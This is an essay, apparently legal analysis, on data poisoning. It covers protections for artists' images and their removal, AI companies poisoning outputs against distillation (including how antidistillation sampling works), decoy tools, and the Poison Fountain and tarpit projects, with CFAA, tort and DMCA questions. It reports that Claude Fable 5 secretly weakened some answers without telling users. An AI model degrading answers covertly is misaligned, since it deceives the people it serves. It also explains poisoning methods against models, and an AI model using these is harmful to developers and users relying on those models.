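The LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research, but attackers may no longer need it. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This worked in eight case studies covering six protection schemes. In a user study on Mist, a tool with the same purpose as Glaze, the method did significantly better than LightShed. Larger and newer editing models removed more of the protection. Pleimling and colleagues also tried and failed to design alterations that would survive their own attack.

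Other researchers are still proposing new protections. *VOID* (2026) reports that its alterations keep much of their effect after blurring, compression and several purpose-built removal methods. This is encouraging, but Glaze also did well in its developers' own tests in 2023. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tries to predict how well a picture will be protected, applying six protection methods at nine strengths to each of 300 artworks. Its main experiments assume that the imitator doesn't try to clean the pictures, whereas *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) treats cleaning as part of the most realistic test.

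On balance, the attackers are ahead at the end of 2026. Their advantage is lasting because an artist has to choose a protection when posting a picture, and anyone who has saved the picture can wait for a better way to remove that protection.

### What the tools are meant to achieve

The developers present Glaze as protection against imitation. They intend Nightshade "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive, according to a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024). Ben Zhao, who leads the project, told Scientific American that the extra cost could in theory persuade companies to pay for images. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), lead author Shawn Shan compared the tool to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and music, and acknowledged that it might cause collateral damage.

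Critics mainly worry about false security. Hönig and colleagues argued that imperfect protection can be worse than none. The University of Chicago team replied that people still use virus scanners and spam filters even though attackers sometimes beat them. The team added that artists can update the tool and treat their pictures again.

Who is right depends on what artists would otherwise do. Someone who would have posted the picture anyway loses some image quality and perhaps a few hours of computing time. Someone who would have kept it offline may now expose it. There may be many people in the second group, since 53% of the artists in the Glaze survey who posted work online expected to cut back or take it down because of AI imitation. But 55% of that group also thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. The critics' argument seems strongest against careless promises about the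 tools, and the developers have been fairly open about the limits.

The spam-filter comparison also fits Nightshade less well than Glaze. When a spam filter fails, some spam gets through, but when Nightshade works too well, people who never copied anything can get bad pictures.

### Does an artist owe the copier a clean picture?

An AI company whose model was damaged by altered images would struggle to show that the artist had breached a duty to it. The two usually have no contract, and any promises the artist made to the hosting website are owed to the website. To claim negligence, the company would first have to explain why an artist should take care to make pictures suitable for a use the artist never agreed to. It would also face the rule that generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss.

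A fraud claim would be hard to make, even though a Nightshade user does mean to mislead the crawler. Fraud normally requires a false statement, and a picture of a car with the caption "car" is accurate by any ordinary standard. The company would have to argue that the artist made a second, false statement in a form that only machines can read. Silence about the alteration wouldn't normally be enough either, because people rarely have a duty to disclose outside a relationship of trust or a business dealing.

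Some states also recognise a residual claim against someone who deliberately and without justification causes harm through otherwise lawful acts. New York calls this prima facie tort and requires the claimant to show that malice was the only motive, but an artist who is protecting commissions also has an obvious financial motive.

The CFAA is a more serious risk for Nightshade than for Glaze. It is still doubtful that leaving a file on a website for a crawler to fetch counts as the transmission that the damage offence requires, but intent would be easier to prove. Nightshade's developers say they don't want to break models, but the tool raises the cost of training only by corrupting a model or making companies fear that it will. An artist who hopes to corrupt a model in order to raise costs still intends the corruption.

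The guide's advice on labels would help a prosecutor here. It recommends against marking pictures as "Nightshaded" because trainers would then identify them and filter them out. An artist who only wanted to stay out of the training set would welcome that and could label every picture. Leaving the label off makes sense if the artist wants companies to face consequences for ignoring their wishes. That aim doesn't make the artist liable, since the other elements of a crime or tort may be missing, but it makes Nightshade harder to describe as a simple opt-out.

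The copier may even owe a duty to the artist. Many sites use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to visit certain pages, though the file cannot block them. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) describes recent scholarship arguing that such a file can sometimes form a contract with the crawler's operator, or give enough notice to support a tort claim.

### If the training is lawful

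American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence presented but thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because large numbers of AI-made works can ruin the market for the originals. In September 2026, the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence's copying of a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains unsettled.

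The reasoning about markets in *Kadrey* helps artists, because imitators compete with them for the same commissions. A person who fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's portfolio to sell pictures in the same style probably has a weaker fair-use defence than a company that trains on billions of images. But copyright does not protect style, so an imitator who avoids unlawful copying may owe the artist nothing.

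Even if the copying is fair use, that doesn't oblige the artist to supply a clean picture. Fair use is a defence to a claim of infringement and gives the copier no right to good material. Similarly, a critic who may lawfully quote a novel isn't entitled to one without mistakes.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) is a rough precedent. Rural, a phone company, had planted invented entries in its directory to catch copiers, and Feist's competing directory reproduced four of them. The Court held that Feist's copying of the listings was lawful because facts can't be copyrighted. Nobody argued that Rural owed Feist anything for the false entries. The comparison with poisoned images is limited because the four fake listings were meant to detect copying and did Feist little harm.

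The lawfulness of training would matter more to an artist who needed a legal justification. If a court found that Nightshade had caused damage the law normally forbids, the artist would want to argue that using it was a justified defence against theft. That argument would largely fail if the copying was lawful.

### Self-help and the spring gun

Self-help means acting to protect one's own rights instead of going to court. Jonathan Bick, writing in Law Journal Newsletters, calls AI poisoning a "legal self-help technique". Yacura (2024), in *Self-Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, presents Glaze and Nightshade in similar terms and observes that OpenAI's opt-out form covers only future datasets. The lack of good alternatives matters because courts are more willing to excuse self-help when the owner had no practical way to get a legal remedy in time.

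The privilege has limits, and the best-known American case about them is *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people kept breaking into. Edward fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. There was no warning outside about the gun. Marvin Katko broke in to take some old bottles and jars, and when he opened the door, the shot badly injured his leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of $30,000 against the Brineys, although Katko had admitted to stealing. Owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure someone unless the intruder also threatens human life.

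Nightshade resembles Briney's gun in that both are hidden and triggered when an uninvited person takes something. But the court reasoned that human safety matters more than property, and a corrupted image generator doesn't physically injure anyone. The artist also uses no force, unlike Briney, whose gun fired at Katko inside the house. An altered picture sits on a public page and has no effect until a company copies it, adds it to a dataset and trains on it. The company could avoid the harm at any of those stages by asking for permission or by filtering.

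Even so, *Katko* only sets a limit on self-help. An artist's method isn't lawful just because it is milder than a shotgun, and a court would probably still ask whether it was reasonable, including whether it was proportionate. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at around $600,000, far more than a licence for 100 pictures would normally cost. The company would say this is the right comparison if 100 pictures really can corrupt a concept. The artist would reply that nobody needs to retrain a whole model when software can find nearly all the poisoned images before training.

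A court might also ask whether the artist gave any warning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law, allows owners to use devices that are unlikely to cause serious injury, such as barbed wire, if these are reasonable and either customary or made known to likely intruders. The rule concerns bodily harm and so applies only by analogy, but it suggests that an artist would be safer with a notice on the website that some of its pictures are protected against AI training. The guide advises against labelling individual pictures as "Nightshaded", but a notice could cover a whole gallery without identifying the poisoned ones. A cautious company might respond by leaving out the whole gallery.

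Harm to bystanders is the most awkward part of the analogy for Nightshade. One standard objection to spring guns is that they shoot firefighters as well as burglars. A Nightshade image can likewise harm a university that is allowed to use the picture as well as a company that ignored the artist's objection, and if it works it also spoils the results of customers who had no part in the copying. A privilege to resist a wrongdoer doesn't normally excuse harm to bystanders. A bystander's claim would still be difficult, because the loss would probably be small, financial and hard to trace to one artist. Glaze is less of a problem because it mostly affects the imitator.

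### Is it unlawful to strip the protection?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US copyright law, protects digital locks. It forbids "circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work", as quoted in the NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests*. A successful claimant can opt for damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proving a loss. If Glaze counted as such a lock, a company that stripped it from 300 pictures could owe $60,000 to $750,000.

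Glaze probably doesn't count as an access control. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a person ordinarily needs to apply some information or process, such as a password, with the owner's authority to get at the work. Anyone can open a Glazed picture in any browser and save it.

Courts have been unwilling to read the word "access" broadly. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* quotes *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), where a federal court in California excluded from the access rule technologies that let people see a work and only restrict copying. Companies accused of scraping YouTube now argue that its protections don't control access, since anyone can watch the videos. Glaze restricts even less than YouTube does. A court could apply the access rule to Glaze only if it treated learning from a picture as a separate kind of access from seeing it or copying it.

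A December 2025 ruling also points against artists. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025), the publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of scraping its websites despite robots.txt files with instructions for OpenAI's crawler to stay away. The court dismissed the § 1201 claim because a robots.txt file is only a request to keep out and doesn't control access. Glaze and Nightshade go further than a request by making the copy less useful, but they don't control access either.

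A second part of Section 1201 covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, including the right to make copies. It bans making and selling circumvention tools but not the act of removing the protection. An artist would first have to show that the alteration restricts something copyright reserves to the artist. That is difficult for Glaze, which protects a style, and not much easier for Nightshade, which lets a company copy the image but damages a model trained on it.

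Even if an artist got past that obstacle, the ban covers only tools that are designed mainly for circumvention, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for circumvention. LightShed might qualify if somebody sold it. Pleimling and colleagues needed only a general image editor, which would not qualify because people use it for all sorts of ordinary work.

Artists might also have trouble getting into federal court. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, argue that unauthorised access alone is too abstract an injury to support a lawsuit there. An illustrator who could show that she had lost paying clients to a model trained on the stripped pictures would have a stronger argument for standing than a publisher who complained only about the access.

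A company's removal of the protection may be more useful to artists as evidence in an ordinary copyright case. A company that deliberately removes Glaze from a picture can hardly claim it didn't know the artist objected. If the training infringes copyright, that knowledge could help prove wilfulness, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work the artist registered in time.

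## AI companies that corrupt their outputs against copying

AI developers have also looked at poisoning the text their own models produce, in order to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Unlike an artist, an AI company normally has a contract with the person who receives the altered text and has taken that person's money. The recipient may also be an honest customer whom the company has mistaken for a copier.

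### The distillation dispute

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service prohibit rivals from distilling those models without permission. The blogger mkotlikov writes in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Anthropic's usage policy bans distilling its Claude models, and that its consumer terms forbid using Claude to build competing products.

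In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers. In April, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models (Toner, 2026).

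In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of gaining unauthorised access and breaking the American companies' terms of use. They also advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), a reporter for the technology news site DIGITIMES, considered this the most striking recommendation because developers would make the changes without telling the user.

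### How antidistillation sampling works

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to alter responses. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is excellent training material for a rival. A model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling adjusts the probabilities just before the draw.

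The defender doesn't know which model the copier is training, so it uses a small stand-in, called the proxy. It first works out which change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on some task, such as maths problems. It then saves a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny step in that direction and therefore slightly worse at maths. For each new token:

1. The main model scores every candidate in the usual way.
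2. The two proxies score the same candidates. If the worse proxy finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, training on that token would tend to make a model worse at maths.
3. The method adds a multiple of this difference to the main model's score and draws a token from the adjusted scores.

The formula is:

adjusted score = (main model's log-probability ÷ temperature) + strength × (worse proxy's log-probability − original proxy's log-probability) ÷ step size

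Temperature sets how random the main model's choices are, and the defender chooses the strength. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the main model gives one word a probability of 50%, another 40%, and everything else 10%. If the second term is −0.2 for the first word, +0.2 for the second and zero for the rest, the probabilities become about 41%, 49% and 10%. A reader may notice nothing, because the second word was already a reasonable choice. Over thousands of tokens, though, the text shifts towards words that mislead a model trained on it.

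Comparing two proxies shows how much harm training on every token would do, without a separate training experiment for each. This works because, for very small steps, the harm done by training on a token is proportional to how much more likely that token becomes as the proxy gets worse.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on maths problems. The student (the model trained on the copied text) came from a different model family than the proxy. At one setting, the main model still answered 70% of the problems correctly, while the student did worse than if it had never trained on the text. Making the main model's word choices more random could harm the student as much, but only when the randomness cut the main model's accuracy to 20%.

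The 70% figure makes the method look better than it is, because it counts only final answers. In a printed example from a setting with about that accuracy, the model's reasoning about a painter's sales consists mostly of the word "fiber" and a claim that its main role is to provide "XML-RPC requests", followed by a correct solution. This would satisfy a customer who wanted only the total, but not one who wanted to check the reasoning. For this reason, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should also measure whether the text is fluent and usable.

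The protection may not last either. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) gave the student further training of a kind that a serious rival would probably do anyway. The harm to the student then almost disappeared at settings that cut the main model's performance by 10% and 30%, and persisted only at a setting that cut it by 86%. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. Their experiments used small models and maths problems, so the largest systems might behave differently, but the results count against degrading everybody's answers.

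Newer methods try to avoid harming customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that models trained on another model's rewritten reasoning scored around 10% on a general-knowledge test, about the same as guessing. The method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the model's writing style only when it detects a suspicious request, and is meant to keep the answer correct. This approach would be much easier to defend in court, provided the detector is accurate.

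### Decoy tools and hidden safeguards

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed a packaging error, according to *Inside Claude Code*. alex000kim (2026), a developer who read the code, found a setting that sends Anthropic's servers a request to insert decoy tool definitions. A tool definition describes an action a model can take, such as opening a file. If a rival recorded the traffic and trained a model on it, that model would learn about tools that don't exist. The security firm Trend Micro separately describes the setting.

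The setting therefore almost certainly existed. The leaked code doesn't show whether Anthropic used it or whether any customer received a decoy, because the company could switch the setting on and off remotely and its servers would insert the decoys.

A different safeguard is better documented. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its technical documentation disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). WinBuzzer (2026) seems to be mistaken in describing this as a measure against distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that Anthropic openly passed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, and that the hidden safeguard was separate. The documentation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* supports this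 reading.

Customers objected strongly, and within about a day Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A weakened answer may not harm a model trained on it, so it isn't necessarily poison, but the customer's legal complaint would be much the same either way.

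### What a paying customer is owed

A distiller who has broken the terms of service has a weak basis for complaint, because in American contract law a serious breach by one side normally allows the other to stop performing. The AI company could therefore close the account and sue. It is less clear that the company could keep the account open, continue charging for it and deliberately supply bad text, because a court might see this as a breach of the duty of good faith implied in American contracts. The company could avoid much of this risk by stating in its terms that it may alter responses when it suspects distillation.

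Honest customers have a stronger case. The law's implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose may not help them, because access to a chatbot looks more like a service and sellers can usually disclaim the promise anyway. AI companies also warn that their models make mistakes, but that warning should cover accidental errors better than deliberate ones. California's Civil Code § 1668 also prevents a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others.

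Failing to disclose the corruption is riskier for an AI company than for an artist, because a seller who advertises one product and secretly supplies a worse one may be liable for fraud. The seller may also violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Only the commission can enforce that section, but many state consumer laws allow customers to sue.

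The commission sued AT&T in 2014 for selling "unlimited" data plans and then slowing heavy users' connections without adequately telling them. AT&T agreed to pay $60 million in 2019. An AI company that secretly degraded answers for heavy users would risk a similar complaint. The security agencies do tell companies to look for unusually heavy use as a warning sign, and that advice might help show that the company had a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't change the company's contracts or exempt it from consumer law.

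The number of honest customers harmed would depend on how well the company detects copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that discouraging copying without discouraging legitimate use is hard. Anthropic found that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Poisoning the answers sent to that network would also affect customers who did not know they were sharing accounts with a distiller.

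Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% and adds that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and still charge for it. At a rate of 0.1%, the system would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. A customer who knows they were charged for a blocked request can complain or go elsewhere. If the company instead inserted subtle errors into those 1,000 answers, some customers might deploy faulty code and lose far more than the price of the request.

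Those customers would struggle to distinguish sabotage from an ordinary mistake by the model. But if they sued, they could demand the company's records, which might show when the safeguard had acted on their requests. Proving causation could then be much easier than tracing a fault in an image generator to one artist's picture.

### Could the copier claim damage?

A distiller might instead sue under the CFAA's damage offence. The AI company sends its text directly to the customer's computer, so transmission is easier to prove than when a crawler collects an artist's picture. Intent would also be easier to prove if the company used a method designed to make other models worse.

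It is harder to say whether the copier's model suffered damage. If the model improved less than the copier hoped, the copier has lost a benefit, but the model is no worse than before. The security agencies describe their aim as reducing this benefit from distillation. The stronger settings of antidistillation sampling make the copier's model worse than it was before training, which looks more like an impairment. Even then, a careful copier will have kept the earlier version and may have lost only the cost of the failed training.

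A distiller would also have to admit the distillation in order to sue, which wouldn't be a problem for a customer with permission to distill. Savani and colleagues note that OpenAI offers distillation as a service. A company that poisoned the text it sold for that purpose would have very little defence.

### Invented entries in maps and dictionaries

Publishers of maps and reference works have long planted false entries to catch copiers. In the 1930s the General Drafting Company put an invented town called Agloe on its map of New York State. By the usual account, the company suspected copying when Agloe appeared on a Rand McNally map, but then learned that someone had built a shop there and named it after the town on the map. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* included the invented word "esquivalience", which later appeared on Dictionary.com.

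In December 2010, Google linked about 100 nonsense search terms to unrelated web pages. Within about two weeks, Microsoft's search engine Bing began to return the same pages for several of them. When Google publicly accused Microsoft of copying in February 2011, Microsoft denied it and said it had learned from what its users clicked on.

Fake words planted in dictionaries prove where copied material came from and do the copier little harm beyond embarrassment. They rarely affect honest readers, since hardly anyone looks them up. Antidistillation sampling has to alter a large amount of text to work, and it is meant to make the copier's product worse. The dictionary practice therefore gives AI companies good support for planting a few markers in their outputs, but not much for degrading answers.

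Proof of copying doesn't always win the case. Fred Worth, who wrote trivia encyclopaedias, planted a false first name for the television detective Columbo and later found it in the board game Trivial Pursuit. He lost his copyright claim in 1987 because copyright doesn't protect facts, which is also why Rural lost to Feist despite having planted invented phone listings. AI companies are better off because their terms forbid distillation even where copyright might allow it. Evidence that a customer had trained on their models' outputs would help prove a breach of contract, although a copier that bought access through a reseller might argue that it never agreed to the terms.

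Decoy tools could serve as such markers. If a rival's model tried to call a tool that existed only as a Claude Code decoy, that would be strong evidence that someone had trained it on Claude Code's traffic. One or two distinctive names might be enough, though a rival who checked its data carefully could remove them. The agencies say the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

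## Poison Fountain and traps for AI crawlers

Artists and AI companies poison data mainly to protect their own work. The people behind Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, want to damage AI systems in general, and they ask website owners to help. Their stated aim makes them easier to accuse of a computer crime than an artist who uses Nightshade. But they rely on the AI company's crawler to fetch the poisoned data, so a court would have to decide who sent it.

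### What Poison Fountain does

The organisers run a web service that generates new faulty code or false text each time a program requests a page. Website owners who take part arrange for AI crawlers to receive this material, while human visitors see the normal site.

The errors are easy to miss. In *Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 opened on the forum Hacker News, a programmer posted a sample program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. The program gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 km, about 1,000 km too much, and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it.

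The organisers are anonymous. One of them told The Register, a technology news site, that project members work for major US AI companies, as Futurism relayed in January 2026. Nobody appears to have confirmed this. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a single developer had written more than half of the posts on the project's Reddit forum, so the group may be small.

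The organisers write on their website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The member who spoke to The Register called Poison Fountain a weapon and argued that nothing else can stop a technology that has already spread around the world. The organisers also ask website visitors to "assist the war effort" by storing and passing on the poisoned data.

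### How far the poison has spread

Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of the service's documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them. They then looked for the service's output in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. In the first half of 2026, the archive collected only 14 documents from the project's own address, ten of them code. It had no record of the one independent site they checked that served the poison. The true total is probably higher, because they searched only for addresses that people disclosed on Reddit, and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

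Filters may not catch much of the code. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the published filters for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check the form of a program but not whether it works. However, the StarCoder2 developers take their code from public repositories instead of web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the poison there. Less of the false text passed, with three published sets of filters for web pages letting through 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of it.

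Nobody has published a test of what happens to a model that trains on this material. The organisers were inspired by research showing that a small amount of poison can be enough to affect a model, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. But in the best-known experiment, which used about 250 poisoned documents, every one taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors constantly change, and a commenter in the Hacker News thread asked how they could achieve anything so specific. The errors may only add a little to the many mistakes already on the web. No AI company appears to have reported any harm from Poison Fountain, and there is no good evidence so far that it has damaged a model.

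### Traps that waste a crawler's time

Other tools, called tarpits, are mainly meant to make crawling expensive. Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, slowly serves crawlers an endless series of linked pages of random text. Zhang and colleagues compared a similar tool, Iocaine, with an ordinary website of comparable design. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but in the Iocaine maze it reached their limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still to visit.

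Aaron, the pseudonymous developer of Nepenthes, told Ars Technica that every page a crawler takes from the trap costs the crawler's owner money (*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*). Critics object that the trap wastes electricity. Aaron replied that AI companies already use so much that switching it off wouldn't help.

Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for a large share of websites, introduced a milder trap for AI crawlers called AI Labyrinth in March 2025. Its pages contain accurate but irrelevant facts, because the company didn't want to spread falsehoods.

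| Tool | What the crawler receives | Main aim | Risk to a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain | Fluent code and text with deliberate errors | To damage AI systems | Real in principle, untested in practice |
| Nepenthes | Endless pages of random text, sent slowly | To use up the crawler's time and money | Small |
| AI Labyrinth | Endless pages of accurate but irrelevant facts | To use up time and identify misbehaving crawlers | Very small |

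A tarpit can still put nonsense into training data by accident. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page, which included a sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

A company whose crawler got stuck might argue that the tarpit impaired the availability of its system, since at least one US court has treated slow processing as damage. But the crawler requests each page itself, and the company can limit how many pages the crawler takes from any one site. AI Labyrinth seems the safest of the three legally, because its pages contain accurate information and a company can avoid the wasted crawling by setting such a limit.

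### Who causes the transmission?

The damage offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires the accused to have caused a transmission. When a crawler requests a page, the site's server sends the poison in its reply, as the owner has set it up to do.

A Poison Fountain participant picks out crawlers and sends them something different from what other visitors receive. This looks more like a transmission than what a Nightshade user does, which is to upload one file that everyone receives. Khanna's doubt about whether merely posting text on a page counts as causing its transmission is therefore weaker here.

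The defendant would say that the company requested the page, but that can't be a complete answer, because somebody who offers a virus disguised as a free game is still responsible when victims click on the download. Unlike a virus, which starts to do harm as soon as it runs, a poisoned page does nothing until the company has stored it, passed it through filters and trained a model on it. The defendant would argue that these decisions caused any damage. The prosecutor could answer that the organisers expected the company to take these steps and designed the poison accordingly.

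Even a prosecutor who won that argument would find it hard to prove that a handful of pages had made the model worse.

### Does ignoring robots.txt permit the damage?

Under the damage offence, the AI company's permission is what matters, because the company owns the computers at risk. A company that sends its crawler where it isn't welcome hasn't agreed to let anyone corrupt its model, even if it is behaving badly. The CFAA also has no exception for retaliation. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2017 and again in 2019 to let hacking victims take limited countermeasures, but it never passed.

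A site owner could argue that a company that collects public pages indiscriminately accepts the risk that some of the content is false. That argument is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but much less convincing for errors someone generated to harm the company. Similarly, permission to delete files didn't excuse the damage in *United States v. Thomas*.

The robots.txt file matters more as evidence of what the owner wanted. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, places hidden links to the poison on a forum's pages, but by default it tells crawlers not to follow them. An owner who uses it can plausibly argue that only crawlers that ignored a clear request would get the poison.

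The project's own service gives no such warning. Zhang and colleagues found that a program requesting its robots.txt file received more generated material instead. The public Nepenthes maze doesn't tell crawlers to stay out either. A crawler that obeys robots.txt can therefore collect the output of both. Common Crawl's crawler did, and its operators say it obeys robots.txt. Many people besides AI developers rely on crawlers. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble lists journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive among them.

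### The union case and the published aim

The closest protest case is the Laborers' International Union's campaign against Pulte Homes. In September 2009 Pulte fired a construction worker, Roberto Baltierra, and the union said it was because of his union T-shirt. The union urged its members to "fight back" by emailing three Pulte executives through the union's server, and hired an automatic dialling service to call Pulte's sales offices.

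When Pulte sued, the trial court thought the company should have alleged that the union knew it was harming computers. On appeal, Judge Deborah Cook disagreed in *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union* (2011). A claimant must allege intent to cause damage, but the defendant needn't have foreseen the exact effects. The court inferred that intent from the number of messages, the dialling service and, in particular, the words "fight back".

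A prosecutor would have much less to infer about the intent behind Poison Fountain, since its organisers have said publicly that they want to inflict damage. The organisers could say that this is political exaggeration, or that by "damage" they mean making AI less profitable. But they also built a service that produces faulty training data, which fits the plain meaning of their words.

The published aim would be most useful to a prosecutor who couldn't prove any damage, because § 1030(b) of the CFAA also makes an attempt a crime. An attempt normally requires intent and a substantial step towards the offence, but not success. Running the service and helping sites connect to it could well be a substantial step. An attempt charge therefore seems the most realistic one against the organisers, though a court would still have to accept that poisoning a model is the kind of damage Congress meant.

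*Pulte* gives such a case only limited support. The court was deciding whether the company's allegations were sufficient to proceed, not whether they were true. The union also didn't dispute that its messages were transmissions, so the decision doesn't address who causes a transmission that the victim requests. And Cook wrote that the volume of the messages injured Pulte, not their content. Fourteen archived documents won't overload a computer system, so a poisoning case would have to rest on their content and its effect on the model's integrity, not on a system's availability.

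### Trespass to chattels

An AI company could also consider suing for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. American courts extended it to computers in the late 1990s, at first in cases about junk email.

The best-known case about automated visitors is *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* Bidder's Edge combined listings from several auction sites, and its program searched eBay up to 100,000 times a day, according to Carroll's summary of the case. In 2000, Judge Ronald Whyte ordered the company to stop searching eBay without eBay's written permission while the case continued. He wrote that eBay would probably be able to prove that the searches had "diminished the quality or value of eBay's computer systems", as quoted in E-Commerce Times' *eBay Wins Round in Bidder's Edge Dispute*.

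Three years later, the California Supreme Court limited the tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails to up to 35,000 employee addresses, criticising how the company treated its staff. Intel spent time trying to block the emails, and employees spent time discussing them. The court ruled against Intel because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or slowed them down. It reasoned that upsetting content no more injures a computer than an unpleasant letter injures a mailbox. The court explained *eBay* and similar decisions as cases where automated searching burdened the website's equipment, or would have if others had copied it.

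These cases fit poisoning badly. In *eBay* the crawler was the trespasser, so a website owner is a more natural claimant than an AI company. Someone who poisons their own site never touches the AI company's computers, which keep storing files and training models as the company intended. The company would also have to persuade a court that a model's parameters, which are information, count as movable property.

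The company's one decent reply to *Hamidi* would be that training data changes the model itself, whereas an email changes the mood of the people who read it. A 2022 California appeal decision gives this a little support. The court rejected a claim against insurers accused of copying people's legal files, and the law firm Severson & Werson notes in its summary that the copied files "were not corrupted". That leaves room for a claim where someone did corrupt a file, but the company would still have to prove a real loss in the model's value.

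Trespass may be more useful to website owners. Noble acknowledges that AI crawlers sometimes slow websites down or knock them offline, and an owner who can prove this has shown the kind of harm *Hamidi* requires. The California Supreme Court also quoted a rule that people may use reasonable force to protect their possession of an object even when the interference is harmless. By analogy, an owner could defend blocking a crawler or slowing it down. Poison is harder to defend this way because it takes effect months later on somebody else's computers, and it protects the owner's server only if it scares crawlers off.

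### Organisers, website owners and toolmakers

Poison Fountain's organisers face the greatest risk because they generate the poison, publish the aim and recruit the participants. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, a person who helps or induces someone to commit a federal crime, or deliberately causes another person to do the criminal act, is as guilty as someone who commits the crime directly. The organisers could therefore be liable even if only the participants' servers sent anything to a crawler. The claim in *Pulte* was likewise against the union and two of its officers, not the members who wrote the emails. If some of the organisers do work for AI companies, they may also have broken their employment contracts.

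A participating website owner sends the poison directly, but may not share the organisers' purpose. Some owners want to hurt AI companies, and others only want crawlers to stop using up their bandwidth. The organisers' statement is evidence of their own intent, which a prosecutor couldn't simply attribute to everyone who joined. But an owner who admitted reading the statement before connecting to the service would find it harder to deny sharing that intent.

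Participants also give up control over what their sites send. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by website owners. One Hacker News commenter warned that a server which blindly passes on a stranger's material could distribute something much worse than bad code. An owner who doesn't know what the poison contained might also struggle to argue that it was mild and proportionate.

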